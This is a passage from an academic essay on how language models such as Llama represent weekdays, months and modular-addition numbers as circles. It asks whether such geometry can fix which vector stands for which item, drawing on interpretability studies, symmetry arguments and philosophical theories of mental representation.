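Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues argue in *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) that copying is only part of the explanation. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring of the same 16 words, and found both shapes in the vectors at once, in perpendicular directions. They argue that copying alone would have produced a single blend. That doesn't necessarily follow, since mixing in neighbours from both arrangements could strengthen a separate pattern for each.

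They also patched late-layer vectors from one prompt into another, which made the model favour the first prompt's arrangement, including links that the second prompt never showed. But the first prompt may have shown those links, so the model might have copied them before the patch. Adding the average difference between grid and ring vectors is a better test of a general signal, because it uses the same vector for every word. This moved the model's preference about 45% of the way from ring to grid, while shuffled and random vectors had almost no effect.

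Even if such a signal exists, models may have trouble using the new arrangement. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that models formed the new geometry but struggled to use it later in the prompt.

### Editing the order of the months

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. Nishi and colleagues used it on their artificial cycles, changing an answer to an entity one to four steps away from the correct one. The editing method also had facts from another of the three cyclic orders that it was supposed to protect. The damage to that order grew sharply once the new answer was more than one step away:

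| Steps between old and new answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy lost on the protected order (percentage points) | 1.9 | 66.7 | 75.5 | 75.4 |
| Distortion of its geometry | 1.80 | 20.84 | 25.32 | 27.28 |

Even edits that corrected a mistake lowered accuracy by about 22 points on average. Three newer editing methods did less damage but followed the same pattern. Greater distortion came with a larger loss of accuracy, but the distortion may not have caused the errors, because the same change in weights could have caused both.

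The distortion score compares the distances between every pair of entities before and after an edit. Swapping two entities raises the score, and Nishi and colleagues take a score of zero to mean that every entity stayed in its place. But on a perfectly regular ring, moving all 2,048 entities one place along would also give a score of zero, even though every vector would belong to a different entity. The score therefore measures damage to the ring's shape but can miss changes in which vector belongs to which entity.

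The researchers also edited real months in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They made 36 edits to statements such as "January is followed eight months later by the month of", replacing "September" with "August", "July" or "June" in separate runs. The further the new answers were from the truth, the more the circle of months lost its shape at layer 19, and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test. The circle broke down in a similar way in Mamba 2.8B, a language model with a different design.

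In each run, all 36 new answers were too early by the same number of months. When they were one month early, a rotation that gave each month the unembedding vector of the next month could have produced them all. This rotation would keep every distance between months the same, but a model that had worked out "September" would print "August". It would also print "November" when asked which month contains Christmas.

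The editing method changed weights in the middle of the network instead, and the circle lost its shape. This is good evidence that editing in false facts about the months can damage their geometry. It doesn't test whether the month names could change places on an intact circle, and none of the edits reversed the order of the months.

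## Whether uneven spacing can identify the days

Seven equally spaced points on a circle can be labelled with the weekdays in 14 ways that keep neighbouring days adjacent, but learned circles are never perfectly regular. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta and colleagues found that neighbouring weekdays lie between 44.33 and 59.81 degrees apart, compared with 51.43 degrees for equal spacing. If all seven gaps differ, every rotation and reflection changes some of the distances, so the only automorphism is the identity.

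Each day then has its own pattern of distances to the others, like a city on a road map. But restoring the names to an unlabelled map also requires a table of uneven distances between named cities. The calendar provides no such table for weekdays, because each day comes exactly one day after the last.

### What makes a circle uneven

Some of the unevenness comes from words with two meanings. Karkada and colleagues converted Wikipedia to lower case, so the verb "may" pulls the month out of place in their word embeddings. In Gemma 2 2B, "May" also stayed out of place through all the layers when the prompt contained only the month's name, but the distortion faded when the prompt was "The month of the year is May".

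Someone who knew that "May" is also a common verb could use this to find the month on an unlabelled plot. However, this clue comes from English spelling, not from the calendar, and the German "Mai" would not provide it. The clue also weakens when the context makes clear that the word means a month.

Storan and colleagues separated the month from the verb before counting word pairs, and their table of months was still uneven, so there must be other causes. One may be that people write more about some times than others. Karkada and colleagues found kinks in the curve of historical years at the two world wars, which they attribute to the many Wikipedia articles about those wars. These kinks reflect something about the years themselves, so someone who knew when the wars took place could use them to find 1914 or 1940.

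### A regular target leaves a tie

To match vectors with days without using names, we can compare two tables. One gives the distance D(i, j) between each pair of vectors, and the other gives the distance T(x, y) between each pair of days. An assignment f gives each vector i a day f(i), and its total mismatch is

L(f) = Σ (D(i, j) − T(f(i), f(j)))²,

summed over all pairs of vectors. The best assignment has the smallest mismatch.

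Now let s be an automorphism of the target, so that T(s(x), s(y)) = T(x, y) for all days x and y. Applying f and then s gives the mismatch

L(s∘f) = Σ (D(i, j) − T(s(f(i)), s(f(j))))² = Σ (D(i, j) − T(f(i), f(j)))² = L(f).

Every term stays the same, whatever the distances in D. So if the target is a regular week, each assignment ties with 13 others, however uneven the network's circle is. In *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, Xu and Kanan (2026) prove this result for any set of items and point out that neither more data nor a better search can break the tie.

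An invented circle shows how this works. Suppose the gaps are as follows:

| | Mon–Tue | Tue–Wed | Wed–Thu | Thu–Fri | Fri–Sat | Sat–Sun | Sun–Mon |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gap in degrees | 46 | 50 | 59 | 52 | 49 | 54 | 50 |

This circle has no automorphism except the identity. The correct assignment has a mismatch of 474 with a regular heptagon over the 21 pairs of days. If we move every name one day along, the 59-degree gap lies between Thursday and Friday instead of Wednesday and Thursday. Thursday and Friday are also one day apart, so the mismatch is still 474. It is the same for all 14 rotations and reflections, but swapping only Monday and Tuesday raises it to about 19,400. The comparison therefore recovers the order of the days but not which day is which.

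Xu and Kanan tested this with colours. When they tried to match nine evenly spaced hues, increasing the number of search restarts 64-fold hardly reduced the errors. The search was working properly, because every solution it found in 300 repetitions was an exact rotation or reflection of the right answer. With nine irregularly placed points and the same amount of noise, the search recovered the right answer however few restarts they allowed.

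The search could also match nine published colours when Xu and Kanan used people's judgements of how similar the colours looked. People judge some steps around the colour circle to be larger than others, so a rotation fits their judgements much worse than it fits the regular model. Uneven spacing can therefore identify the members of a circle when the target is also uneven.

### Month lengths and weekends

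Months vary naturally in length, with 28 or 29 days in February and 30 or 31 in every other month. A relabelling that preserves these lengths must leave February in place, which excludes every rotation except the identity. The only reflection that leaves February in place swaps December, which has 31 days, with April, which has 30, so it is excluded too. The identity is therefore the only relabelling left.

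February's exact length matters here. If we knew only which months have 31 days, we couldn't rule out the reflection that leaves April and October in place. It swaps January with July and February with June, among others, and in each pair either both months have 31 days or neither does.

Month lengths can help identify a network's vectors only if the vectors reflect them. If the network placed each month according to the date of its midpoint, the gaps between neighboring months would range only from 29.1 degrees, on either side of February, to 30.6 degrees, between July and August and between December and January. Other irregularities could easily hide such small differences. In Storan and colleagues' word embeddings, for example, the two waves that form the yearly circle differ in strength, which alone would stretch the circle into an ellipse with gaps from about 26 to 34 degrees.

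Individual dates contain more information about month lengths. Karkada and colleagues treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word and found that the 365 dates form a closed curve. If the dates were evenly spaced, 730 rotations and reflections would preserve the curve. Grouping the dates by month would rule out all of these except the identity, because only February has 28 days and the month lengths on either side of it don't mirror each other. But the grouping comes from the names of the dates, since an evenly spaced curve has no visible boundary between January 31 and February 1.

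The weekend could serve the same purpose for weekdays as February does for months. Suppose the target has gaps of 55 degrees between Friday and Saturday and between Sunday and Monday, and 50 degrees between all other neighbours. If a network's circle had exactly these gaps, only two assignments of days to points would fit perfectly: the correct one and the reflection that swaps Saturday with Sunday. To exclude the reflection, we'd need another difference, such as a smaller gap between Friday and Saturday than between Sunday and Monday.

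For the invented circle in the table, however, this target leads to the wrong answer, because the circle's unevenness has nothing to do with weekends. The target does break the tie between the rotations, but the correct assignment has a mismatch of 824, while two others have the lowest possible mismatch, 264. Both of those treat Thursday and Friday as the weekend.

Gupta and colleagues report only the range of the gaps in Llama, not which days each gap separates, so we can't tell from their measurements whether the weekend causes any of the unevenness.

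### Identifying digits from connections

Irregular relations can identify the parts of some networks. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with one output neuron for each digit. Lässig shuffled these neurons and kept only a table of how similar their incoming weights were.

Lässig named the neurons in a new network by comparing its table with the average table of five networks with known labels. A computer tried all 3,628,800 ways of matching the two. For networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, the best match was correct for every neuron. For networks trained without dropout, it was correct for only 38% of neurons, compared with 10% for guessing. Both kinds of network recognised digits about equally well, so good performance doesn't guarantee that the connections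 identify the digits.

This can work because digits aren't evenly related. A handwritten 4, for example, looks more like a 9 than a 0. When Lässig used only two output neurons, accuracy fell to the 50% expected from guessing. The similarity between two neurons is the same in both directions, so swapping them leaves it unchanged.

The digit names come from the labels on the five reference networks, and the pattern of similarities shows only which neurons correspond across networks. Lässig's reply to this objection is that the matching finds structure already in the networks and doesn't impose it. That is a good reply about the pattern, because the same pattern appears in networks with different numbers of neurons and layers. But if Lässig had swapped the labels "4" and "9" in all five reference networks, the method would have swapped them in every new network too.

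In another test, Lässig shuffled the input neurons and estimated how far each one's pixel lay from the centre of the image. The estimates accounted for up to 84% of the variation. However, rotating or reflecting a square image leaves these distances unchanged, so the result doesn't show that one can tell left from right using the connections.

Lässig's method would fail for modular addition with a prime modulus. Training on the full addition table is equally likely to produce any frequency, so over enough runs the average distance would be the same for every pair of numbers. Every way of matching a new network to those averages would then fit equally well. For weekdays, the method could work only if different networks had similar uneven gaps.

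### Matching images with words

Researchers have also tried to match the vectors of separately trained models without examples of which vectors belong together. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) introduces a method that translates vectors from one text model into those of another. Matching images with text is harder. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) averaged the vectors for each category, such as "cat", in image models and in language models, then matched the categories using only the distances within each model.

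Both kinds of model tend to place cats nearer to dogs than to aeroplanes, and these differences in distance make matching possible. The accuracy depended heavily on which categories the researchers chose, and they developed a way to find sets likely to match well.

In a later study, *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) matched individual images and captions by looking for a rotation or reflection that would line up the image vectors with the text vectors. On average, 15.4% of the candidates were closer than the correct one, compared with 50% for random matching. For CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, the figure was 0.06%. The method still identified the right category for 47.4% of images in a standard set with ten categories. It worked better when the two models' distances were more alike.

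*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) reports that matching real embeddings only by their overall distributions failed to match individual items. Adding a few known pairs made the method work. Similarly, naming two days on an evenly spaced weekday circle is enough to identify the rest.

Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, assume that two models represent the same data and that we can recover the same distances from each. They prove that the unpaired match between the models is then unique exactly when no relabelling except the identity preserves both the distances and how common each part of the data is.

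They illustrate this with data spread over a sphere. If the data are spread evenly, every rotation and reflection preserves them. Adding more data around one point leaves only the rotations around that point and the reflections through it. Adding a second, smaller concentration elsewhere leaves one reflection. A third concentration, placed off the line of symmetry, rules out that reflection too, much as the month lengths do for the year.

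Syrota and colleagues also prove that perfect symmetry is exceptional for the continuous data they study. An arbitrarily small change can remove it, and once it is gone, a small enough change can't restore it. This supports the objection that real circles are never exactly ambiguous. But the objection applies only when both sides share the same irregularity, and people designed the week to have equal steps. With limited or noisy data, a very small irregularity may also be unusable.

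Xu and Kanan's colour experiments show how much this matters. They took 93 sets of internal vectors from image models, split the neurons behind each set into two halves, and tried to match the halves using nine colours. None of the 93 sets was perfectly symmetric, but when the colours were a published set of nearly evenly spaced hues, 75.3% of the matches were badly wrong, meaning they moved many colours a long way. The figure fell to 2.2% with nine colours chosen to avoid symmetry.

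### The wrong month and the wrong number

None of these matching studies reports results for weekdays or months. Early translation systems trained on text in two languages, without any translated sentences, provide a few examples. *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (2017) gives an example in which the system translated the French "octobre" as "May" and changed 1,073 to 1,064, choosing the right category but the wrong member in both cases.

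We'd expect these errors if the relations among months or numbers were too regular to identify each one. But the same system translated "April" and "2008" correctly, and we can't tell from a few selected sentences how common the errors were. *An Effective Approach to Unsupervised Machine Translation* (2019) describes an earlier system that translated 34 as 32. The paper's newer system made no such errors in the same examples.

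*Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022) reports similar mistakes with other words. Systems trained without translated text often confused nouns that appear in similar contexts. They also translated "red" well, "yellow" less well and "orange" poorly. In about a quarter of the languages, the system translated "English Language" as the name of that language. This suggests that two words can have matching roles in their own languages while referring to different things.

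A direct test for weekdays would compare the circles in several language models. Researchers could remove the names from one circle, match it to another using only the distances, and see how often the best match paired every day correctly. If the gaps in the two circles were unrelated, the best of the 14 rotations and reflections would be right about one time in 14. A much higher rate would show that the models have similar uneven spacing. Researchers would still need to know which vector was Monday's in at least one model, because the match would only transfer names from one model to another.

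## Where theories of representation find the missing content

Matching two models' circles by shape can transfer labels from one to the other, but it can't supply the original labels. Philosophers of mind have long disagreed about what determines the content of a brain's representations. In *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, Facchin separates two questions that a theory of representation may try to answer: why a state represents anything at all, and why it represents one thing and not another. The weekday circle mainly raises the second question, which is why Llama's vector for "Monday", if it represents a day, represents Monday and not Thursday.

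### Content from resemblance

One answer is that internal states represent what they resemble. Vectors don't look like days, so the resemblance has to be between the relations among the vectors and the relations among the days. O'Brien and Opie proposed such a theory in *Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation* (2004). In *How Does Mind Matter?*, O'Brien illustrates the idea with the metal strip in a thermostat, which bends as the air temperature changes. Each amount of bend corresponds to a temperature, and the order of the bends matches the order of the temperatures.

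O'Brien argues that this match explains more than the causal link between air and strip does. The thermostat would still run the furnace properly if the strip's bends happened to match the temperature without the air causing them, but not if the strip warmed up with the air and kept its shape.

The thermostat's bends also match anything else with the same order, so resemblance seems to leave their content undetermined. O'Brien replies that the thermostat's behaviour ties the whole set of bends to air temperature, and that resemblance then determines which temperature each bend represents.

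The second step works for the thermostat because a range of temperatures has a coldest and a hottest member. If the strip registers eleven temperatures from 15 to 25 degrees, and "more bent than" has to match "warmer than", only one pairing of bends with temperatures fits. Llama's behaviour may tie its circle to the weekdays, but because the weekly cycle has no ends, there are still 14 ways to pair points on the circle with days, or seven if the later layers determine which way round the days run.

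O'Brien could reply that behaviour also fixes what individual vectors represent, since Llama gives different answers for Monday and Thursday. But then behaviour fixes the content that O'Brien says resemblance fixes. Resemblance would still have a smaller role, because once behaviour has matched two of the days to their points, the circle determines the other five.

Robert Cummins defended a purer resemblance theory in a 1996 book. According to Millikan (2021), *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, the theory holds that a representation represents everything isomorphic to it equally. The weekday circle would then represent the week in all 14 ways at once, along with seven people around a table. To explain error, Cummins adds a target, which is whatever the system has the job of representing at the time. If a chess program has the job of representing the current position,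 it makes an error when it produces a structure that matches a different position.

Cummins wants to keep content separate from use. One example in the chapter *More about Error* is a field mouse that has to recognise hawks. A fast system that often mistakes crows for hawks but never misses a hawk may serve the mouse better than a slower, more accurate system. Accuracy and usefulness are therefore different, and Cummins thinks theories of meaning as use fail to distinguish them.

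A regular circle undermines this account of error. Suppose Llama reads "Monday" and a researcher replaces the vector for Monday with the one for Thursday. The target is a week with Monday marked, and the representation is a circle with one point marked. The two are isomorphic whichever point is marked, so the account would count Thursday's vector as correct even though Llama then gives the wrong answer. Chess has a milder version of the problem. Once neither side can castle, a position and its left-right mirror image allow the same moves, mirrored, so a structure that records only the possible moves fits both.

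Millikan's objection to Cummins is more general. One structure can often be mapped onto another in more than one way, so some initial pairings must be "given" in addition to the structures. On Millikan's own theory, these pairings come from the part of the system that uses the representation. Evolution or learning has equipped that part to read the representation by a definite rule. In Llama, it would be the later layers. Training has shaped them to treat Thursday's vector as representing Thursday, so the replacement does count as an error.

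### Newman's objection

The idea that structure alone can't fix content is older than this debate. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we know the physical world beyond our experience only by its structure. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that we would then know little more about that world than how many things it contains.

If we pair each of seven coins with a different day of the week, in any order, and call two coins "linked" when their days are neighbours, the coins have the structure of a week under the relation "linked". We could do this with any seven things, so knowing that a set has this structure under some relation amounts to knowing only that it has seven members.

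The usual reply is to require a relation that holds independently of the pairing, such as the distance between two vectors. This rules out made-up relations such as "linked". The claim that Llama's weekday vectors form a circle is then very informative, because seven random vectors would almost never form one.

Requiring the pairing to preserve relations that are real or important reduces the 5,040 possible pairings of points with days to 14. This requirement can't exclude any of those 14, because the automorphisms that turn one into another preserve the same relations. Only another relation, or a direct link between a point and a day, could narrow them further.

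In *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, Isaac (2019) argues that when philosophers and scientists talk of isomorphism outside mathematics, they make claims on two levels with different standards of precision. Once the levels are separated, Isaac argues, the charge of triviality disappears. This may help against Newman's objection, but not with automorphisms, which cause the same difficulty even in mathematics, where the relations are exact.

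### i and −i

Mathematicians introduce i as a square root of −1, but −i is one too. Swapping the two, which is called complex conjugation, turns every complex number a + bi into a − bi. The swap preserves all sums and products and leaves every real number unchanged. Any true statement about i that uses only sums, products and real numbers is therefore also true of −i.

Negation in modular addition is the same swap. On a circle of frequency k, place the token x at the complex number

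z(x) = cos(2πkx/113) + i sin(2πkx/113).

Multiplying two of these points adds their numbers, because z(a)z(b) = z(a + b). The token −x lies at the conjugate of z(x). Writing z* for the conjugate of z, the circle's contribution to the score for the answer c is a positive weight times the real part of

z(a) z(b) z(c)*.

Conjugating all three points conjugates their product, which leaves its real part unchanged, so the network's scoring formula doesn't distinguish 14 from 99. For addition modulo 4, at frequency 1, the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 lie at 1, i, −1 and −i, so negation swaps i and −i.

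Philosophers have asked how "i" can name one of two such similar numbers. Robert Brandom raised the problem in 1996 for Gottlob Frege's philosophy of mathematics, which requires a name to pick out a definite object that we can tell apart from others. Stewart Shapiro answers that "i" works like the letter in "let r be one of the roots", rather than like an ordinary name. The letter lets a mathematician reason from an arbitrary choice as long as the choice stays the same.

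James Ladyman addresses what makes i and −i two numbers rather than one. They add up to zero, but neither gives zero when added to itself. This relation is enough to establish that there are two numbers, but not which of them is i. The same holds for 14 and 99 modulo 113, and for any two points on the weekday circle, since no point is, for example, three steps from itself.

Shapiro's account suits the symbols in an addition table well, because whoever writes the table can let a given symbol be any non-zero number, as long as they keep to that choice. But a network differs from the complex numbers in that a researcher can point at the row of the embedding table that belongs to the token "14", whereas nobody can point at i. Researchers can therefore tell which vector is which, and the remaining question is what the vector stands for.

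A second difference is that the complex numbers keep their symmetry under both addition and multiplication, but the numbers modulo 113 lose theirs once multiplication is included. For example, 14 × 14 is 83 modulo 113. Negation would turn this into 99 × 99 = 30, which is false, because 99 × 99 is also 83. A nonzero multiplier m preserves products only if m × ab = m² × ab for all a and b, which forces m to be 1.

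If a network were trained on both tables with the same tokens, only one labelling would fit its task. The relations in the task would be enough to identify 14, without using the shapes of the circles. So the ambiguity between 14 and 99 comes from training on addition alone.

### Relations that the system uses

In Nicholas Shea's theory, a match between relations contributes to content only if the system exploits it. Later processing must respond to the relation between the internal states, and the matching relation in the world must matter for the task. This excludes made-up relations like "linked", because nothing in the network responds to them.

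The place cells in a rat's brain meet the condition. In *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, Shea describes how the cells fire in chains while the rat isn't moving, with each chain corresponding to a possible route. The brain finds the shortest route between two places by selecting the shortest chain between the corresponding cells.

Which place a cell stands for depends on where the rat is when the cell is active, not on the chains. On most routes the chains might be irregular enough to identify the places anyway. But on a circular track with twelve identical, evenly spaced feeding points, the connections between the cells would fit the track in 24 ways. All 24 pairings would preserve the relation that counts under exploitation, so only the link between a cell's activity and the rat's location would determine which pairing is correct.

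The weekday circle may not be a structural representation by Shea's standard. In a structural representation, such as a map, a relation between parts of the representation has content. Shea contrasts this with families of signals that are merely organized, in which similar signals stand for similar things but only one occurs at a time. In the honeybee's dance, more waggles mean that the nectar is farther away, but the other bees don't compare one dance with another.

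A question such as "What day is two days after Monday?" produces a vector for Monday, and the later layers have no vector for Tuesday to compare it with. Networks that learn modular addition do combine two number vectors, but Shea counts a similar case, in which a neuron's firing rate is the sum of two other neurons' rates, as organized. In both cases, each vector's place in its own family matters, not the relation between the two.

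Classifying the circle as organized doesn't remove the ambiguity. Shea imagines a lookout who signals the size of an approaching army by the brightness of a lantern. A scheme in which a dimmer light meant a larger army would also give similar signals similar meanings. Similarity therefore doesn't determine the direction of the scale, and on a circle it doesn't determine the starting point either.

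Calling the network's addition a simulation doesn't settle which numbers it represents either. Facchin describes an older theory of Cummins's, on which a system represents a process by going through matching steps, as when a shop's computer subtracts the items sold from the items in stock. But if every number counted pairs of items instead of single items, every subtraction would still be correct. Applying a multiplier to every number in modular addition likewise keeps every sum correct, except that the numbers wrap around.

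Artiga doubts that structural representations are a distinct kind. A cell in a cricket's ear, for example, switches on when a bat's ultrasound is present. One can easily find a relation between "on" and "off" that matches a relation between sound and silence, but the cricket uses only the individual states. Ruling out such simple detectors requires extra conditions, and Artiga suspects that the explanation then comes from those conditions.

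The cricket's cell also shows that definite content may need very little structure. If the only relation between the cell's two states is that they differ, they can be matched to sound and silence in two ways. The effect of ultrasound on the cell determines which match is correct.

### From the vector to the word, and from the word to the day

A natural response is to combine resemblance with causation. In *The Nature and Implementation of Representation in Biological Systems*, Collins (2009) starts from the idea that a representation has to refer to something and convey something about it. Causal history determines what it refers to, and a match between relations determines what it conveys. Collins adds the causal part because any one structure is isomorphic to a great many others, which he calls the non-uniqueness problem.

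This division suits the weekdays. The position of Monday's vector fixes which two other vectors represent the neighboring days, and this holds under all 14 pairings. The day it represents then depends on its causal link to the token "Monday".

Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, offer a more formal account, which shows exactly where such a link comes in. Let b be an occurrence of a weekday's name in a text and f(b) the internal state that goes with it. For a point a on the circle, let g(a) be the name that goes with that point. Their basic condition, applied to this case, is that for every a and b,

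f(b) lies at point a exactly when b is an occurrence of the name g(a).

If we can choose both f and g freely, all 5,040 pairings of points with names satisfy the condition, because we can change f to match any change of names in g. But if f has to be the process by which Llama turns a word into a vector, only one g satisfies it. The condition then singles out Monday's vector because f already links words to vectors.

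Mamak and Miłkowski also argue that a system can detect errors by comparing several such correspondences with one another. This would reveal a rotation in one of them but not a rotation that affected all of them equally, just as comparing two clocks doesn't reveal that both are an hour fast.

Llama's vector for "Monday" is triggered by the word "Monday", which can appear on any day of the week, so the vector is almost no evidence about whether today is Monday. On a theory that an internal state represents whatever it reliably accompanies, the vector would represent the word rather than the day.

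Suppose people in another world began counting the days of the week one day later than we did, so that their Mondays fall on our Tuesdays, and their working weeks and religious services shifted with the names. If they wrote about the week without giving dates, their texts could be identical to ours, and a model trained on them could have the same weights as one trained on ours. Yet "Monday" in their texts would refer to our Tuesdays. This is a calendar version of Hilary Putnam's twin-earth argument, one of the thought experiments that O'Brien cites for the view that content depends partly on things outside the head.

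The way people use the word "Monday" closes this gap. Nothing inside the model could, because the model is the same in both worlds. If a model can inherit the meanings of the words it was trained on, as a child can talk about Julius Caesar without having met him, then its vector for "Monday" can refer to Mondays. Otherwise, the vector refers only to a word. A model that read the date from a clock and sent out reminders would have a more direct link to the days.

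In modular addition, the vector for "14" may represent nothing beyond the symbol. Numbers don't cause anything, so no causal chain could lead from the number 14 to the network. If we say the vector stands for the token "14" and its role in the addition table, no content is missing. We could also say it stands for the number 14, but only by the researchers' convention.

### Content as a description that researchers add

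On a deflationary view such as Egan's, it is a mistake to ask for the one true content of a vector. A scientific theory of a system includes its physical states and the mathematical function it computes. Researchers then add a gloss describing what the states are about in everyday terms, to connect the theory with the ability they want to explain. Egan's position is more modest than the usual one, described in *How to Think about Mental Content*, that representations are physical states with both causal powers and meaning.

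Egan's view fits the modular-addition networks well. The theory would describe a function on 113 tokens with the structure of addition, and that structure gives no reason to call a vector "14" rather than "99". On this view, researchers need no reason for the label beyond their own convention.

The choice of names isn't arbitrary, though. A researcher who moved every name one step along Llama's circle would predict the wrong answers, unless they also renamed the words in the questions and answers to match.

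A good gloss therefore has to follow the token assignment, the same fact that determines content in a causal theory. The two positions differ over whether that fact gives the vector its content or gives us a reason to describe the vector in a certain way. Both lead to the same predictions for every change to the network, so no experiment on it could decide between them.

### What an explanation needs besides the circle

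Representation is supposed to help explain behaviour, but critics have long objected that the physical state alone seems to cause the behaviour, so its content appears to have no effect. Supporters of structural representation reply that the state's shape determines its content. Because shape affects what a brain or network does, they argue, content would too.

Facchin sets out this reply in *Neural Representations Unobserved* and adds that structural content is never ambiguous. If two parts of a map stand in the right relation, they represent that two particular places stand in the corresponding relation. But Facchin assumes, for simplicity, that part A of the representation corresponds to part A of the target, part B to part B, and so on. This is harmless for a map of Europe, where the distances allow only one pairing. A regular weekday circle allows several, so the assumption takes for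 granted the pairing we wanted to explain.

The circle is also a problem for one condition in the account that Facchin examines, that better resemblance makes success more likely. On a map of a ring road with evenly spaced towns, someone could move every name one town along. No dot would stand for two towns, and every distance between named towns would still be right, but a traveller who used the map to find a particular town would end up in the wrong one.

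Facchin examines single neurons, maps in the brain and larger patterns of activity, and concludes that neuroscientists haven't observed any structural representations there. If so, he argues, those who want to explain the mind by its physical mechanisms can't also rely on representations.

A similar doubt applies to language models. Facchin's conditions require a single representation whose parts match the parts of its target. Researchers get a weekday circle by collecting vectors from many separate runs, and in an ordinary run most of the seven points don't occur. The unembedding does contain vectors for all seven days, but the network only compares its final vector with each of them. It doesn't use the relations among the days the way a person reading a map uses the relations among places.

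Mechanistic explanations lose less without the claim that shape alone determines content than this scepticism suggests. Millière and Buckner describe a mechanistic explanation as one that identifies a system's parts, how they affect one another and how their organisation produces the behaviour. Many such explanations don't depend on which point has which name. For example, swapping every number with its negative changes neither the explanation of how angles add on a circle nor the explanation of why several circles together separate the right answer from its close competitors. These explanations hold under every automorphism of the relations they cite, so they don't need shape alone to determine content.

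An explanation of why Llama answers "Wednesday" and not "Saturday" also has to mention that the word in the question was "Monday", that the embedding table gives this word a particular vector, and that the last steps of the network turn the result into the word "Wednesday". These are all parts of the mechanism, so the explanation is still mechanistic.

Millière and Buckner count something as a cause if changing it, with everything else held fixed, would change the outcome. The assignment of tokens to vectors passes this test, because giving "Monday" another day's vector changes the answer while the circle keeps its shape. A vector's position also passes in models that use their circles, so neither cause makes the other redundant.

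Defenders of structural content can make a strong case from generalisation. The small transformers saw only 30% of the addition table in training and used their circles to compute the rest. A list matching vectors to tokens would not explain how they got new sums right, so describing each vector only by its token would leave out what the networks had learned.

One argument against geometry fixing content is that a network with spare capacity can give each month its own vector without arranging the vectors in a circle. A circle is neither necessary nor sufficient for connecting a vector with January.

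These arguments are compatible because the first is about relations between days or numbers, and the second is about which day or number each vector stands for. Collins's division of labour accommodates both, unlike a resemblance theory that leaves out the links to tokens.

How far those links have to reach depends on what we want to explain. If someone asks Llama what day is two days after Monday, the weights and the prompt are enough to explain why it answers "Wednesday". To explain why that person then arrives for an appointment on the right day, we also have to include the other people who call that day Wednesday.
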